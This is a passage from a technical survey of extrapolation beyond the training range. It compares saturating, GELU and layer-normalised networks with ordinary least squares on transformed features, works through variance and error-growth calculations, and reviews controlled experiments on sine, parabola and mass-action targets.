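The plateau can also be far from the last value in the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with 64 sigmoid units on x² between −3 and 3. The target is 9 at both ends, but the network levelled off near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other. For some distance these plateaus are a better guess than 9, but the error grows without limit further out.

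A saturating network does well outside the training range when the target is also flat there. Dakhmouche and Gorji report an average mean squared error in that region of 0.0018 for a standard sigmoid network on a tanh target, against 1.172 on a sine. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated tanh targets but not quadratic, cosine or linear ones. For the tanh target, Xu and colleagues used training inputs from −100 to 100 and test inputs from −200 to 200. The target is practically constant over the new region, so the network only had to keep its output at a value it had already reached.

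### GELU networks diverge on both sides

A GELU unit computes zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is again the standard normal probability. Its output is almost exactly z for large positive z and almost zero for large negative z. One might expect from this curve that a GELU network's predictions would become nearly linear on one side of the data and nearly constant on the other.

Rocha and colleagues show why that is usually wrong. Take two units, one with input weight 1 and the other with input weight −1, and add their outputs. Since Φ(−x) = 1 − Φ(x), the sum is

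xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1).

The bracket is close to 1 far to the right and close to −1 far to the left, so the sum behaves like |x| and grows on both sides, even though each unit is flat on one side. In a whole network, units with positive input weights produce the slope on the right, and units with negative input weights produce the slope on the left. Fitting a symmetric curve such as x² generally takes both kinds.

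In one test, a network with 64 GELU units was trained on x² between −3 and 3. After training, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Far from the data, the network's slope was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, so it predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200. The correct value at both points is 40,000. In a second test of 15 networks with widths from 4 to 128, 14 diverged on both sides. The other had only positive input weights, so its output approached a constant on the left.

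Within the plotted range, from −6 to 6, Rocha and colleagues' GELU network was still closer to the parabola than their ReLU and sigmoid networks. They attribute this to its two opposing straight tails, which approximate a parabola tolerably over a short distance. ReLU networks also have such tails, so this cannot be the whole explanation. GELU units are smooth, and those whose curved part straddles the edge of the training range may keep bending the output upwards just beyond it.

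### Layer normalisation bounds the output

A small change to the architecture can make a ReLU network level off too. Layer normalisation takes the values in one layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose it acts on the weighted sums wⱼx + bⱼ in the first layer. When x is large and positive, the offsets bⱼ hardly matter. The normalised value for unit j is then close to

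(wⱼ − mean of the w's) / (standard deviation of the w's),

which does not contain x. The later layers receive almost the same numbers at x = 1,000 as at x = 2,000, so the output hardly changes. The offsets matter less in proportion to 1/x, so this flattening can be much more gradual than the exponential saturation of tanh.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer norm anywhere in the network is enough to keep predictions bounded far from the training data. They used the neural tangent kernel, K, to analyze infinitely wide, fully connected networks of any depth, trained until convergence. For an ordinary ReLU network, K(x, x) grows without limit as the input x moves away from the origin. They proved that for some finite training set, the network's prediction, averaged over random starting weights, also grows without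 limit. Their proof uses a set whose inputs all lie at angles of less than 90 degrees to one another, with suitable targets.

With layer normalisation, K(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. A limit on the predictions follows from the kernel formula. Each entry K(x, xᵢ) is at most C in absolute value, so the vector of n such entries has a length of at most C√n. The vector of training targets has a length of at most √n times the largest target. Inverting the kernel matrix of the training inputs multiplies lengths by at most 1/λ, where λ is the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. The average prediction is therefore at most

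nC·max|y| / λ

at every input, however distant. Ziomek and colleagues print this limit with the largest target under a square root, which cannot be right, since doubling every target doubles the average prediction. The correction does not affect their conclusion that the output is bounded.

However, the limit can be very large when two training inputs lie close together, because their rows in the kernel matrix are nearly identical, which makes λ small. Ziomek and colleagues describe the limit as a worst case that may not be tight. It also depends on how the network was trained. They prove that a network with layer normalisation can have weights that minimise the training loss and still give arbitrarily large outputs, so the architecture alone does not guarantee a limit.

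The toy experiments used finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. The training data came from a sinusoid, a straight line and a quadratic, each a function of one input. For each function, one version of the network had no layer normalisation, and the others had it before every hidden layer, only the first, or only the last. Each version was trained from five random starts. Outside the training range, the networks without normalisation continued the local trend at the edges of the data in a straight line, while those with it quickly levelled off. The position of the normalisation made little difference.

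On the quadratic and the sinusoid, both continuations eventually go wrong, although the plateau's error on the sinusoid stays bounded. On the straight line, layer normalisation makes extrapolation worse, because the ordinary network correctly continues the trend. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded prediction need not be correct and that continuing a linear trend is right for some data. Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim about divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, since image networks often revert towards a constant.

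### Ordinary networks just past the boundary

Most practical extrapolation uses finite-width networks at moderate distances from the data, where neither the far-limit theorems nor the infinite-width theorems apply. The results for ReLU and tanh networks of fixed size hold for any trained weights, but only in the limit far from the data. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues gives a rate of convergence, but it assumes infinite width and a single hidden layer. The layer-normalisation theorems allow more layers but also assume infinite width, and they concern an average over random initialisations, which an individual network may not match.

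Ordinary networks change their features during training, but infinitely wide networks in the NTK regime do not. The twelve-unit networks of Rocha and colleagues improved mainly by moving their bends, which stay almost fixed in the NTK regime. A deep network can change its features in more complicated ways, because the inputs to each later layer shift as the earlier layers learn. None of these theorems predicts the slope that such a network will have at the edge of its data.

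Even with one hidden layer, a network's output just outside the training range is hard to predict. Suppose the training range is from x = 1 to x = 2. If w and b start from the same normal distribution, about 10% of the units initially bend inside that range, and about 12% bend between x = 2 and x = 10. A network with 64 units would start with about seven bends in the second interval. If those bends stay there during training, the output can change slope at each of them.

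About half of the bends above the training range belong to units with positive input weight w, which are zero at every training input. Gradient descent on the training error never changes these units, so beyond their bends they add the random slopes they had at initialization. The rest belong to units with negative w, which are active throughout the training range. Training adjusts these units, but the training error depends only on their sum inside the range, which is a straight line. Units with different bends outside the range can add up to the same line, so the training error does not determine where they switch off.

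### A parabola trained on 1 to 2 and tested on 2 to 10

The errors of these continuations are easy to calculate for y = x², with training inputs from 1 to 2 and test inputs spread evenly from 2 to 10. Assume that the model fits the training range perfectly, so that all of its error comes from extrapolation. The mean of the target over the test interval is

(10³ − 2³) / (3 × 8) = 41.33.

A network trained on x² that continues the tangent at x = 2 predicts 4x − 4. Its error at x is (x − 2)², which averages 8²/3 = 21.33 from x = 2 to 10. Dividing by 41.33, the average of x² over the same range, gives a normalised error of 51.6%. A network that holds its last value predicts 4 throughout this range. Its average error is 41.33 − 4 = 37.33, which gives 90.3%, not much better than the 100% for predicting zero.

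The line 2x starts from the same point with a slope of 2, the lowest that the minimum-weight calculation above allowed. Its error falls between the other two, and all three errors depend heavily on how far the test interval extends:

| Test interval | Tangent, 4x − 4 | Lower slope, 2x | Constant, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 5.3% | 21.1% | 36.8% |
| 2 to 10 | 51.6% | 71.0% | 90.3% |
| 2 to 100 | 94.1% | 97.0% | 99.9% |

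A saturating network may level off above 4, as the sigmoid network of Rocha and colleagues levelled off above 9. That would reduce the error, but even the best constant for the interval from 2 to 10, which is 36, has a normalised error of 58.1%, worse than the tangent's. The best straight line for the same interval has an error of 9.7%, but finding it would require data from the test interval, and the line would not meet the parabola at x = 2, where the training data end.

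## Why linear regression on the right features extrapolates, and how its error grows

For the parabola with training data from x = 1 to 2 and test data from 2 to 10, continuing the tangent gave a normalised error of 51.6%. A regression of log y on log x, fitted to the same noise-free data, has zero error on that interval and every other. The proof is short but relies on one strong assumption about what happens outside the training range.

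### Exact recovery

Aguilar and colleagues state two sufficient conditions in Lemma 4. First, the features are linearising, which means that the transformed target ψ(f(x)) equals a linear function g* of φ(x) at every x. Second, the training data are noise-free and determine the coefficients of g* uniquely.

Under the first condition, the data lie on g*, so g* has zero squared error. Under the second, no other coefficients achieve this, so OLS returns g*. Undoing the label map then gives ψ⁻¹(g*(φ(x))), which equals f(x) at every x. The out-of-range error is therefore zero however far the test inputs lie from the training range.

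Three familiar families of functions meet the first condition. For a sine wave with amplitude A and phase θ, the addition formula gives

A sin(x + θ) = (A cos θ) sin x + (A sin θ) cos x,

which is linear in sin x and cos x. Taking logarithms deals with the other two.

| Target | Features | Label | Linear form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sin(x + θ) | sin x, cos x | y | (A cos θ) sin x + (A sin θ) cos x |
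| a·x^β, with a and x positive | 1, log x | log y | log a + β log x |
| a·e^(βx), with a positive | 1, x | log y | log a + βx |

Each form has two unknown coefficients, so two exact observations are usually enough. For the power law and the exponential, the two inputs only have to differ. For the sine wave, they must not be a multiple of π apart. For example, 2 sin(x + π/6) is 1 at x = 0 and √3 at x = π/2. The first observation gives the coefficient of cos x, which is 1, and the second gives the coefficient of sin x, which is √3. Together they determine the wave at every x. A second observation at x = π would not have given the coefficient of sin x, because sin x is zero there too. Two inputs drawn at random from an interval meet these conditions with probability one.

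The mathematics is textbook material, as Aguilar and colleagues say. The difficult part is the "every" in the first condition, because no observation inside the training range can confirm it. For example, the frequency of the sine wave has to be correct before fitting, since sin 1.1x is not a linear combination of sin x and cos x.

The second condition also matters. A ReLU network can represent y = x exactly, so it meets the first condition for that target. It fails the second because its units can bend outside the training range, where the data don't determine the network's output.

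### Wrapping and compressing

When the training inputs cover a full period, sine and cosine features map every new input among the training points, so the regression only has to interpolate. Even a model that cannot extrapolate could do well with these features.

Taking the logarithm of x brings a distant test point closer to the training data, but still leaves it far outside the training range. If the training inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, then x = 10 is 29 standard deviations from their mean, or 9.7 on the scale of log x. The model must therefore continue in a straight line beyond the training data, as OLS does.

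This difference determines whether the error grows with distance when the data are noisy. Without noise, OLS recovers the target exactly in both cases.

### How noise grows with distance

Suppose each label contains independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Write η for the list of n noise values. The OLS coefficients then differ from the true ones by (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀη, and the prediction at a new input x differs from the truth by φ(x)ᵀ times this vector. The prediction error has mean zero and variance

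σ² φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x),

where φ(x) includes a 1 if the model has a constant. With a constant and one feature z, this becomes

(σ²/n)·(1 + (z − z̄)²/s²),

where z̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of z in the training data. Far from the data, the standard error is thus proportional to the distance from z̄. For inputs spread evenly from 1 to 2, the standard error at x = 10 is 29 times σ/√n if the feature is x, and 9.7 times σ/√n if the feature is log x. (The σ in the second case is the noise in whatever label the regression uses, such as log y.)

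With sin x and cos x as the features and inputs spread evenly over a full period, ΦᵀΦ is n/2 times the identity matrix. The variance is then

(2σ²/n)(sin²x + cos²x) = 2σ²/n

at every x, so a prediction a thousand periods away is as precise as one inside the training range.

Much of this still holds if the data cover only part of the circle. With inputs spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, about a sixth of a period, the variance rises to a maximum of 12.6σ²/n at x = π/2, then falls, and repeats this pattern indefinitely.

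### Polynomials trained on −1 to 1

Powers of x have the opposite effect to a logarithm, since they stretch distances outside the data. Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2019), in *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth*, write the variance in a form that makes the stretching easy to calculate. They replace the powers by polynomials q₀, q₁, …, q_d that span the same space but have mean square 1 over the training inputs, and whose products with one another average zero. The matrix ΦᵀΦ is then n times the identity, and the variance is (σ²/n)K(x), where

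K(x) = q₀(x)² + q₁(x)² + … + q_d(x)².

For inputs spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, q_k is √(2k + 1) times the Legendre polynomial P_k. The first four Legendre polynomials are 1, x, (3x² − 1)/2 and (5x³ − 3x)/2, which at x = 2 equal 1, 2, 5.5 and 17. Their contributions to K(2) are therefore 1, 3 × 2² = 12, 5 × 5.5² = 151.25 and 7 × 17² = 2,023. The total K(2) is 13 for a straight line, about 164 for a quadratic and about 2,187 for a cubic.

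| Degree | x = 1 (edge) | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 13 | 49 | 301 |
| 2 | 9 | 164 | 2,810 | 112,052 |
| 3 | 16 | 2,187 | 168,822 | 43 million |

With 100 observations and a noise level of 0.1, the cubic's prediction at x = 2 has a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.036 for the straight line. This difference remains even if the true function is a straight line. Each added degree multiplies the variance at x = 2 by about 13, while the average variance over the training range rises only from 2σ²/n for the line to 3σ²/n for the quadratic and 4σ²/n for the cubic.

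Even without random noise, if the error e is a polynomial of degree d, K(x) is the largest possible ratio of the squared error at x to the mean squared error over the training range. We can write e as c₀q₀ + … + c_d q_d, so its mean square over that range is c₀² + … + c_d². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, e(x)² is at most that sum times K(x), and some choice of the c's reaches this limit. For example, a cubic fit with a root-mean-square error of only 0.01 between −1 and 1 could be wrong by as much as 0.47 at x = 2.

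Choosing where to measure reduces these numbers only to about a third of their values for evenly spread inputs. Hoel and Levine, cited by Bos and colleagues, found the arrangement of measurements that minimises the variance at one chosen point outside the range. With that arrangement, K(x) is the square of the Chebyshev polynomial of degree d, which at x = 2 equals 4, 49 and 676 for d = 1, 2 and 3. For a straight line, three quarters of the measurements should be at x = 1 and the rest at x = −1. However, such a design uses only d + 1 positions, and a polynomial of degree d can pass through the average at each of them, so no one could tell from the data that the degree was too low.

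### The transfer coefficient

*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* assesses error over a whole region instead of at a single point. It uses the transfer coefficient, which is the mean squared error in the extrapolation region divided by the mean squared error in the training region. Multiplying the training region's error by an upper bound on this coefficient gives an upper bound on the extrapolation region's error.

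Such a limit follows from the features alone if the model's error is a linear combination of them, e(x) = wᵀφ(x). Let B be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the training region and A its average over the extrapolation region. The mean squared errors in the two regions are then wᵀBw and wᵀAw, so the transfer coefficient is

wᵀAw / wᵀBw.

Its largest value over all w is the largest λ for which the generalised eigenvalue problem Av = λBv has a nonzero solution v. The v for this λ gives the shape of the worst-case error.

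A and B depend only on the features and on where the inputs lie, not on the labels. A physicist could therefore calculate the limit before measuring anything in the new region. Estimating the in-range error does require labels, but noise in held-out labels makes that error look larger on average, which errs on the safe side.

If the extrapolation region shrinks to one point, λ is simply K(x). For a region of some width, take training inputs between −1 and 1 again and test inputs spread evenly from 1 to 3. With a straight line, using the features q₀ = 1 and q₁ = √3·x, B is the identity matrix and

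A = [ 1, 2√3 ; 2√3, 13 ].

Its eigenvalues satisfy λ² − 14λ + 1 = 0, and the larger one is 13.9. The worst error is a multiple of 1 + 6.46x, which crosses zero near the middle of the training range and grows linearly in magnitude beyond the range.

The same paper compares its bound with an earlier one by Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, which uses only the degree and the volumes of the regions. The earlier bound multiplies (2d)^(2d) by powers of the volume ratios and quickly becomes too large to be useful:

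| Degree | Worst case at x = 2 | Worst case, 1 to 3 | Volume bound, 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13.9 | 32 |
| 2 | 164 | 254 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 5,875 | 5,971,968 |

The eigenvalue limit has two weaknesses, one of which is numerical. High powers of x look almost alike on a narrow range, so B is nearly singular, and the researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to stabilise the calculation. This can only lower λ, so the computed number is not strictly an upper bound.

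The more serious weakness is that the bound requires the error to be a combination of the chosen features, which generally means that the target must be one too. If we fit a straight line to x² between −1 and 1, the best line is the constant 1/3, with a mean squared error of 0.089. At x = 2 the squared error is 13.4, which is 151 times as large, although the limit on this ratio for straight lines is 13. The limit of 164 for quadratics does hold, but using it requires knowing that the target is at most quadratic. In the paper's own tests, the bound held for all five physical targets, even though only one lay exactly in the class of polynomials used.

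### Growth with distance for polynomials and waves

A polynomial error of degree d eventually grows like xᵈ, so its square grows like x²ᵈ. If an extrapolation region of fixed width moves away from the data, the worst-case transfer coefficient follows a power law with exponent 2d. Far from the data, doubling the distance multiplies the coefficient by 4 for a straight line, by 16 for a quadratic and by 64 for a cubic. The volume bound grows one power faster than the worst-case coefficient, with exponent 2d + 1. On the physical targets, the measured coefficients also grew roughly as power laws, but with smaller exponents that the theory does not predict.

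Random Fourier features are a fixed set of cosines of the form cos(ωx + b), with frequencies ω and phases b drawn at random before fitting a linear model. They have no polynomial degree, and their absolute values never exceed 1. An error made up of these cosines can still be much larger outside the training range than inside it, because cosines with large coefficients may nearly cancel inside the range but not beyond it.

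*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions* gives two limits on this effect for a single input. Write each cosine as a sum of two complex exponentials with frequencies ω and −ω, and let k be the number of different frequencies in the whole set. The first limit is a power law,

(C·|I|/|P|)^(2(k−1)),

where |P| is the length of the training interval, |I| is the length of the shortest interval containing both regions, and C is a constant. This limit keeps growing with distance.

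The second limit is the same at every distance from the training interval. Let S be the sum of the squared absolute values of the k exponentials' coefficients. Anywhere on the line, the squared error is at most kS, because each exponential has absolute value 1. Inside the training interval, the mean squared error is at least μS, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products between the exponentials. The transfer coefficient is therefore at most k/μ. Shifting the interval only changes the phases of the exponentials, so μ depends on the interval's length but not its position.

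For sin x and cos x with training inputs from −0.5 to 0.5, the frequencies are 1 and −1, so k is 2. μ is 1 − sin 1, or 0.159, and the ceiling is 12.6, the same as the limit on the variance found earlier. Adding a constant feature introduces a third frequency, zero. A constant and cos x are hard to tell apart over such a short interval, so μ drops to 0.00094 and the ceiling rises to about 3,200. With dozens of random frequencies, the growth must still stop, but the ceiling can be so high that it gives little idea of where.

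### Targets that are only smooth

A scientist may know that a target function is smooth without knowing which features can express it exactly. Polynomials can then serve as general-purpose features. For functions of one input, *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) gives a nearly complete answer to how far polynomials can extrapolate when the data contain errors. It assumes equally spaced samples between −1 and 1, each wrong by at most ε.

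The answer uses two numbers from the results of Adcock and colleagues: ρ, for the smoothness of the function, and ζ = x + √(x² − 1), for the distance of the prediction. Let Q be an upper bound on the function's size in the ellipse that ρ describes. At x, a least-squares polynomial of degree M misses the function by about Q(ζ/ρ)^M, which shrinks as M grows, and magnifies the sample errors to about εζ^M, which increases. The two are equal when ρ^M = Q/ε, so the best degree is about

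M = log(Q/ε) / log ρ,

provided there are more than about 4M² samples. Substituting this degree gives an error of roughly

Q(ε/Q)^α, with α = 1 − log ζ / log ρ.

The exponent α can be read as the fraction of correct digits that remain after extrapolation. It is 1 at the edge of the data and falls to 0 at x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, which for 1/(1 + x²) is the limit of √2 given earlier. For this function, half of the digits remain at x = 1.1 and only 29% at x = 1.2. Ignoring constant factors, samples accurate to one part in a million give an error of about 0.001 at x = 1.1, 0.02 at x = 1.2 and 0.14 at x = 1.3, where the function itself is only about 0.4.

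Demanet and Townsend also prove that no method, linear or nonlinear, can do substantially better on such data. They construct a function that stays within ε of zero throughout the training range and is as large outside it as their error formula allows. A sample error of ε can hide this function completely, so no algorithm can distinguish it from zero, and a neural network cannot avoid this limit by fitting the samples more closely.

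If the errors are instead independent random noise, averaging over more samples helps, but slowly. Raising the degree by one requires more than ζ² times as many samples to keep the noise under control, and ζ² is about 3.5 at x = 1.2.

Smoothness alone allows extrapolation over an even shorter distance when the function is smooth only in a narrow strip along the real line. *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (Trefethen, 2019) considers a function that is analytic and bounded in a strip extending one unit above and below the real line, and known approximately at one end. The number of correct digits falls by a factor of ten for every 1.47 units along the strip. Getting three correct digits at a distance of 2π requires starting with about 45,000.

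Sine satisfies these assumptions, since its absolute value never exceeds 1.55 in the strip, and 2π is one full period. Knowing only that the function is smooth and bounded in the strip is not enough to predict the next period from any realistic data. If we also know that it is a combination of sin x and cos x, we can predict every later period from two observations.

### Errors in an exponent

A label map changes how the regression's errors appear on the original scale. In a log–log regression, a fitted exponent that is too high by δ multiplies the prediction by an extra factor of 10^δ each time x grows tenfold. With δ = 0.05 this factor is 1.12, so the prediction is 12% too high after x grows tenfold, 26% too high after it grows a hundredfold, and about twice the correct value after it grows a millionfold. This error grows slowly compared with that of the polynomials above, which is the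 main practical advantage of the logarithm.

An error of 0.05 in the exponent is realistic. In the experiment by Aguilar and colleagues with the target x², 150 observations between x = 1 and x = 2 have noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. This noise is 20% of the target near x = 1 and 5% near x = 2. When this difference is taken into account, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.053 for the fitted exponent, so the prediction at x = 10 is typically wrong by about 10%.

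The error grows faster for exponential targets than for power laws, because log y is regressed on x instead of log x, so the logarithm doesn't shorten the distance from the data. For the other target in that experiment, 4^(x−1), the same calculation gives the slope a standard deviation of 0.036, which is smaller than for the power law, but x = 10 is 8.5 units from the middle of the data. The logarithm of the prediction there has a standard deviation of 0.30, so a typical error is around a third of the correct value.

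The logarithm also distorts the noise. Aguilar and colleagues note that least squares on log y is the maximum-likelihood method only if the noise multiplies the target and the logarithm of the noise is normal, but their experiment adds the noise. The logarithm exaggerates downward errors relative to upward ones, so it lowers the average of log y, by 0.02 near x = 1 but by only 0.001 near x = 2. This raises the fitted exponent from 2 to about 2.02, which makes the prediction at x = 10 about 4% too high on average. More observations reduce the random error but not this bias. Regressing y on x² would avoid the bias but requires assuming the exponent.

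### Undoing the logarithm

Even with perfect coefficients, exponentiating a prediction of log y does not give the mean of y. Suppose log y equals g(x) plus normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. Half of the outcomes lie above exp(g(x)) and half below, so exp(g(x)) is the median. The high outcomes lie further from it than the low ones do, which pulls the mean up. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) derives the size of the gap by averaging the exponential of the noise, which gives

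mean of y = exp(g(x)) · exp(s²/2).

The correction is 2% for s = 0.2, 13% for s = 0.5 and 65% for s = 1. *Back-transformations in random-effects meta-analysis* gives a medical example, in which the logarithm of a risk ratio averages 0.58 across studies. The median ratio is exp(0.58) = 1.79, and the mean is higher, so reporting 1.79 as the average would understate it.

Whether to correct depends on what the prediction is for. Someone forecasting total costs or total demand needs the mean, so the correction helps. If the noise is measurement error that multiplies a true value, and is as likely to raise the reading as to lower it, the median is the true value and the correction would move the estimate away from it.

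When the noise is not normal, the usual correction is Duan's, which multiplies the prediction by the average of the exponentiated residuals. This correction assumes that the errors are independent of the inputs, as *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias* (2026) points out. Extrapolation relies heavily on that assumption because the residuals all come from the training range.

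The same paper connects the bias to exponents that vary from one unit to another, as when some households respond more strongly to income than others. Suppose exponents vary normally with a standard deviation of 0.1. The spread of log y then grows with log x, and the mean exceeds the median by a factor of exp(0.005·(log x)²). This factor is at most about 1.002 between x = 1 and x = 2, so residuals from that range would give no reason to correct for it, but the factor reaches 1.27 at x = 1,000.

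## Controlled experiments that change only the features or only the model

An MLP on raw x and a linear regression on log x differ both in their inputs and in how they extrapolate. Comparing their errors cannot show which difference matters, so controlled experiments change one at a time.

### ReLU networks on five kinds of target

In an early set of tests, Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on raw inputs and varied the target, using linear, quadratic, cosine and square-root functions and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the inputs' absolute values. For the nonlinear targets, each training set held 20,000 noise-free examples with one, two or eight inputs. Training inputs reached 0.5 or 1 from the origin, and test inputs reached 2, 5 or 10. They also varied the networks' depth, width and initial learning rate, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. From each run, they kept the version with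 the lowest error on validation data from the training range, so out-of-range accuracy did not affect the choice.

The networks extrapolated linear targets well under many different settings. The settings mattered more for the L1 norm, where one network extrapolated |x| correctly but another with different settings failed. The networks generally failed on the other three targets.

Two details of the scoring affect how bad these failures look. Xu and colleagues divided each error by the correct value, which exaggerates errors on the cosine target wherever it passes near zero. Their test regions also include the training region, which makes the failures look smaller. With one input, a training range from −1 to 1 and a test range from −2 to 2, half of the test inputs fall inside the training range. With eight inputs and the same ranges, the share is one in 256.

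Rocha and colleagues also varied the training data for linear targets. Their standard training sets had 10,000 examples with up to 32 inputs and covered every direction from the origin. When they held one input at 0.1 throughout, or kept some inputs always positive or always negative, the networks often failed to extrapolate. The researchers attribute the success of ReLU networks on linear targets to the networks' piecewise linear form, but the failures on restricted data show that this form is not enough. OLS would recover a noise-free linear function from positive inputs alone, provided that no input is a linear combination of the others and a constant. If an input were held at 0.1, however, a regression with a constant term could not separate that input's effect from the constant either.

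### Sine: one network, two feature maps

Aguilar and colleagues changed only the features in their test on sine, giving one version of the network x and the other sin x and cos x. The network had five hidden layers of 256 tanh units, or about 264,000 weights. They trained each version on a grid of 128 noise-free points between −π and π, making 3,000 passes through the data from each of three random seeds, and tested it on 128 points between π and 3π.

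Both versions had an in-range error of 0.3%. Out of range, the error was 155.9% for the version with x and 0.3% for the version with sin x and cos x. OLS on sin x and cos x had an error of 0.0% in both regions.

An error of 155.9% is worse than always predicting zero, but about as expected from a curve that levels off. A constant prediction of −1 has an average error of 1 on this interval, where the average absolute value of sine is 2/π, so it would score 157%. Continuing the tangent at x = π in a straight line would score 493%, so saturation kept the error much smaller than linear extrapolation would have.

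Aguilar and colleagues also ran a close variant of the experiment with 100 seeds instead of three. They trained the networks on 4,096 points from one full period and tested them on the next. The root-mean-square error averaged 0.949 for networks given x and 0.004 for networks given sin x and cos x, so luck with the seeds does not explain the difference.

The network succeeds because these features place every test input among the training points, so its out-of-range error must match its in-range error. The test is strong evidence that features matter, but it gives little reason to prefer OLS to an MLP, since the two differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

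### A parabola: one feature map, two models

The test on x² separates the models much more clearly. Aguilar and colleagues drew 150 training examples between x = 1 and x = 2, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.2, and tested on 300 points between 2 and 10. They trained a network with the same five tanh layers for 2,000 passes from three seeds.

With log x as the input and log y as the label, OLS had an out-of-range error of 3.2% and the network 83.3%. Their in-range errors were almost the same, at 1.0% and 1.4%. The network trained on raw x and y had an out-of-range error of 85.1%, so taking logarithms barely reduced the network's error outside the training range.

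The error for OLS was probably a little low by chance. OLS has no random starting weights, so the variation of 1.7 percentage points between seeds must come from the data. For this design the variance formula implies an average error of around 7%, and the mean of three draws can easily fall below that. Even 7% would be far below the network's error.

Log features make extrapolation work for OLS but not for the network because the logarithm, unlike sine and cosine, leaves the test points outside the training range. Inside that range, the transformed data lie close to a straight line, and both models fit it. Beyond it, OLS continues the line because it can only produce power laws from these features. The network can produce many other curves. Its tanh units level off as log x grows, so its predictions of log y, and therefore of y, level off too.

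If a prediction stays below x² throughout the test interval, its normalised error depends only on the average prediction. An error of 85.1% then corresponds to an average prediction of about 6.2, and 83.3% to about 6.9, whereas the target averages 41.3. The training data end at y = 4. A constant prediction of 4 would give an error of 90.3%, and extending the tangent at x = 2 would give 51.6%. The 85.1% error is much closer to that of the constant, as expected for a tanh network that rises a little past the data and then flattens.

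Aguilar and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the raw data, using sparse regression with only a constant and x as candidate terms. Its in-range error was more than twice the network's, 2.8% against 1.2%, but it did better than the network out of range, with an error of 61.8%.

### How much of the failure comes from tanh

Aguilar and colleagues attribute the 83.3% to the MLP not using the linear relation between log x and log y. That is true of their network, but the choice of tanh may account for most of the 83.3%. Far from the data, a ReLU network on log x and log y would continue in a straight line in those coordinates, which is a power law on the original scale. If it were correct at x = 2 but continued with an exponent of 1.8 instead of 2, it would predict about 72 at x = 10. The correct value is 100, and a tanh network that had levelled off might predict 7.

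A ReLU network might not do this well. The slope of its last piece could depend on a few noisy points, and the network's output might bend again beyond the data. Xu and colleagues' theorem on linear targets does not apply here, because it requires training inputs on both sides of the origin, and the logarithms of numbers between 1 and 2 are all positive. Still, the 83.3% comes from one tanh architecture with one training recipe, so it does not establish a limit on MLPs in general.

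*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) trained three MLPs to predict the gradual settlement of soil under a load. Each had two hidden layers of 32 units, and only the activation function differed (ReLU, tanh or sigmoid). Between year 2 and year 10, outside the training range, the root-mean-square error was 104 mm for ReLU and 32 mm for tanh and sigmoid. The ReLU network predicted about 290 mm at year 10, which was 190 mm too high, while the other two levelled off too early. Levelling off led to smaller errors here because settlement slows down over time, unlike x², which keeps getting steeper.

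### Mass-action kinetics with two substances

The third test has two inputs. Under mass-action kinetics, two substances react at a rate proportional to the product of their concentrations. Aguilar and colleagues used a system in which the concentration x₁ changes at the rate

F − B·x₁ − R·x₁x₂,

where F is a constant inflow, B sets the outflow and R sets the speed of the reaction. The equation for x₂ is the same with the two concentrations exchanged. They set F = 0.5, B = 0.1 and R = 1, and the models had to predict the rates of change from the concentrations.

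Both concentrations ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 in training, and test points came from the rest of the square from 0 to 2. The results are averages over three seeds. The description omits the number of training points and the noise level, but the rates must have been noise-free because OLS recovered the constants to machine precision.

OLS had an out-of-range error of 0.0% on the features 1, x₁ and x₁x₂ (with the concentrations x₁ and x₂ swapped for the second equation). The MLP's out-of-range error was 16.9% on the same features and 24.4% on the raw concentrations. Its in-range error was 1.4% on the features and 0.5% on the raw concentrations, so a comparison based only on in-range error would have slightly favored the raw concentrations, which did worse out of range.

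As with the logarithm, these features leave the test points outside the training data. If x₁ is positive, x₁ and x₁x₂ determine both concentrations, so a test point never has the same features as a training point. The product x₁x₂ is at most 1.44 in training but reaches 4 in the test region, and about a third of the test points have a product above 1.44. The training data don't constrain a tanh network's output there, while OLS extends the plane it fitted to those data.

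The mass-action kinetics test extrapolates less far than the parabola test. Its test region extends at most 0.8 beyond a training interval 0.8 wide, while the parabola's extends 8 units beyond an interval of width 1. The lower errors therefore do not show that mass-action kinetics is an easier target than a parabola.

### Linear regression without the right features

To separate the effect of the model from that of the features, we also need OLS on the raw inputs. For noise-free data spread evenly over the training range, we can calculate its errors directly from the target functions. The best line for sine between −π and π has a slope of 3/π², or about 0.30, and keeps rising over the test interval, where it has an error of 300%. The best line for the parabola has an error of 61.7%, close to the 61.8% that Aguilar and colleagues measured. For mass-action kinetics, the best plane differs from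 the target by (x₁ − 0.8)(x₂ − 0.8), which gives an error of about 36%.

The table shows these calculated values alongside the out-of-range errors that Aguilar and colleagues measured. "Transformed" means sine and cosine for the sine target, logarithms of both x and y for the parabola, and the product feature for mass-action kinetics.

| Model and inputs | Sine | Parabola | Mass action |
|---|---|---|---|
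| OLS, raw (calculated) | 300% | 61.7% | 36% |
| MLP, raw | 155.9% | 85.1% | 24.4% |
| OLS, transformed | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
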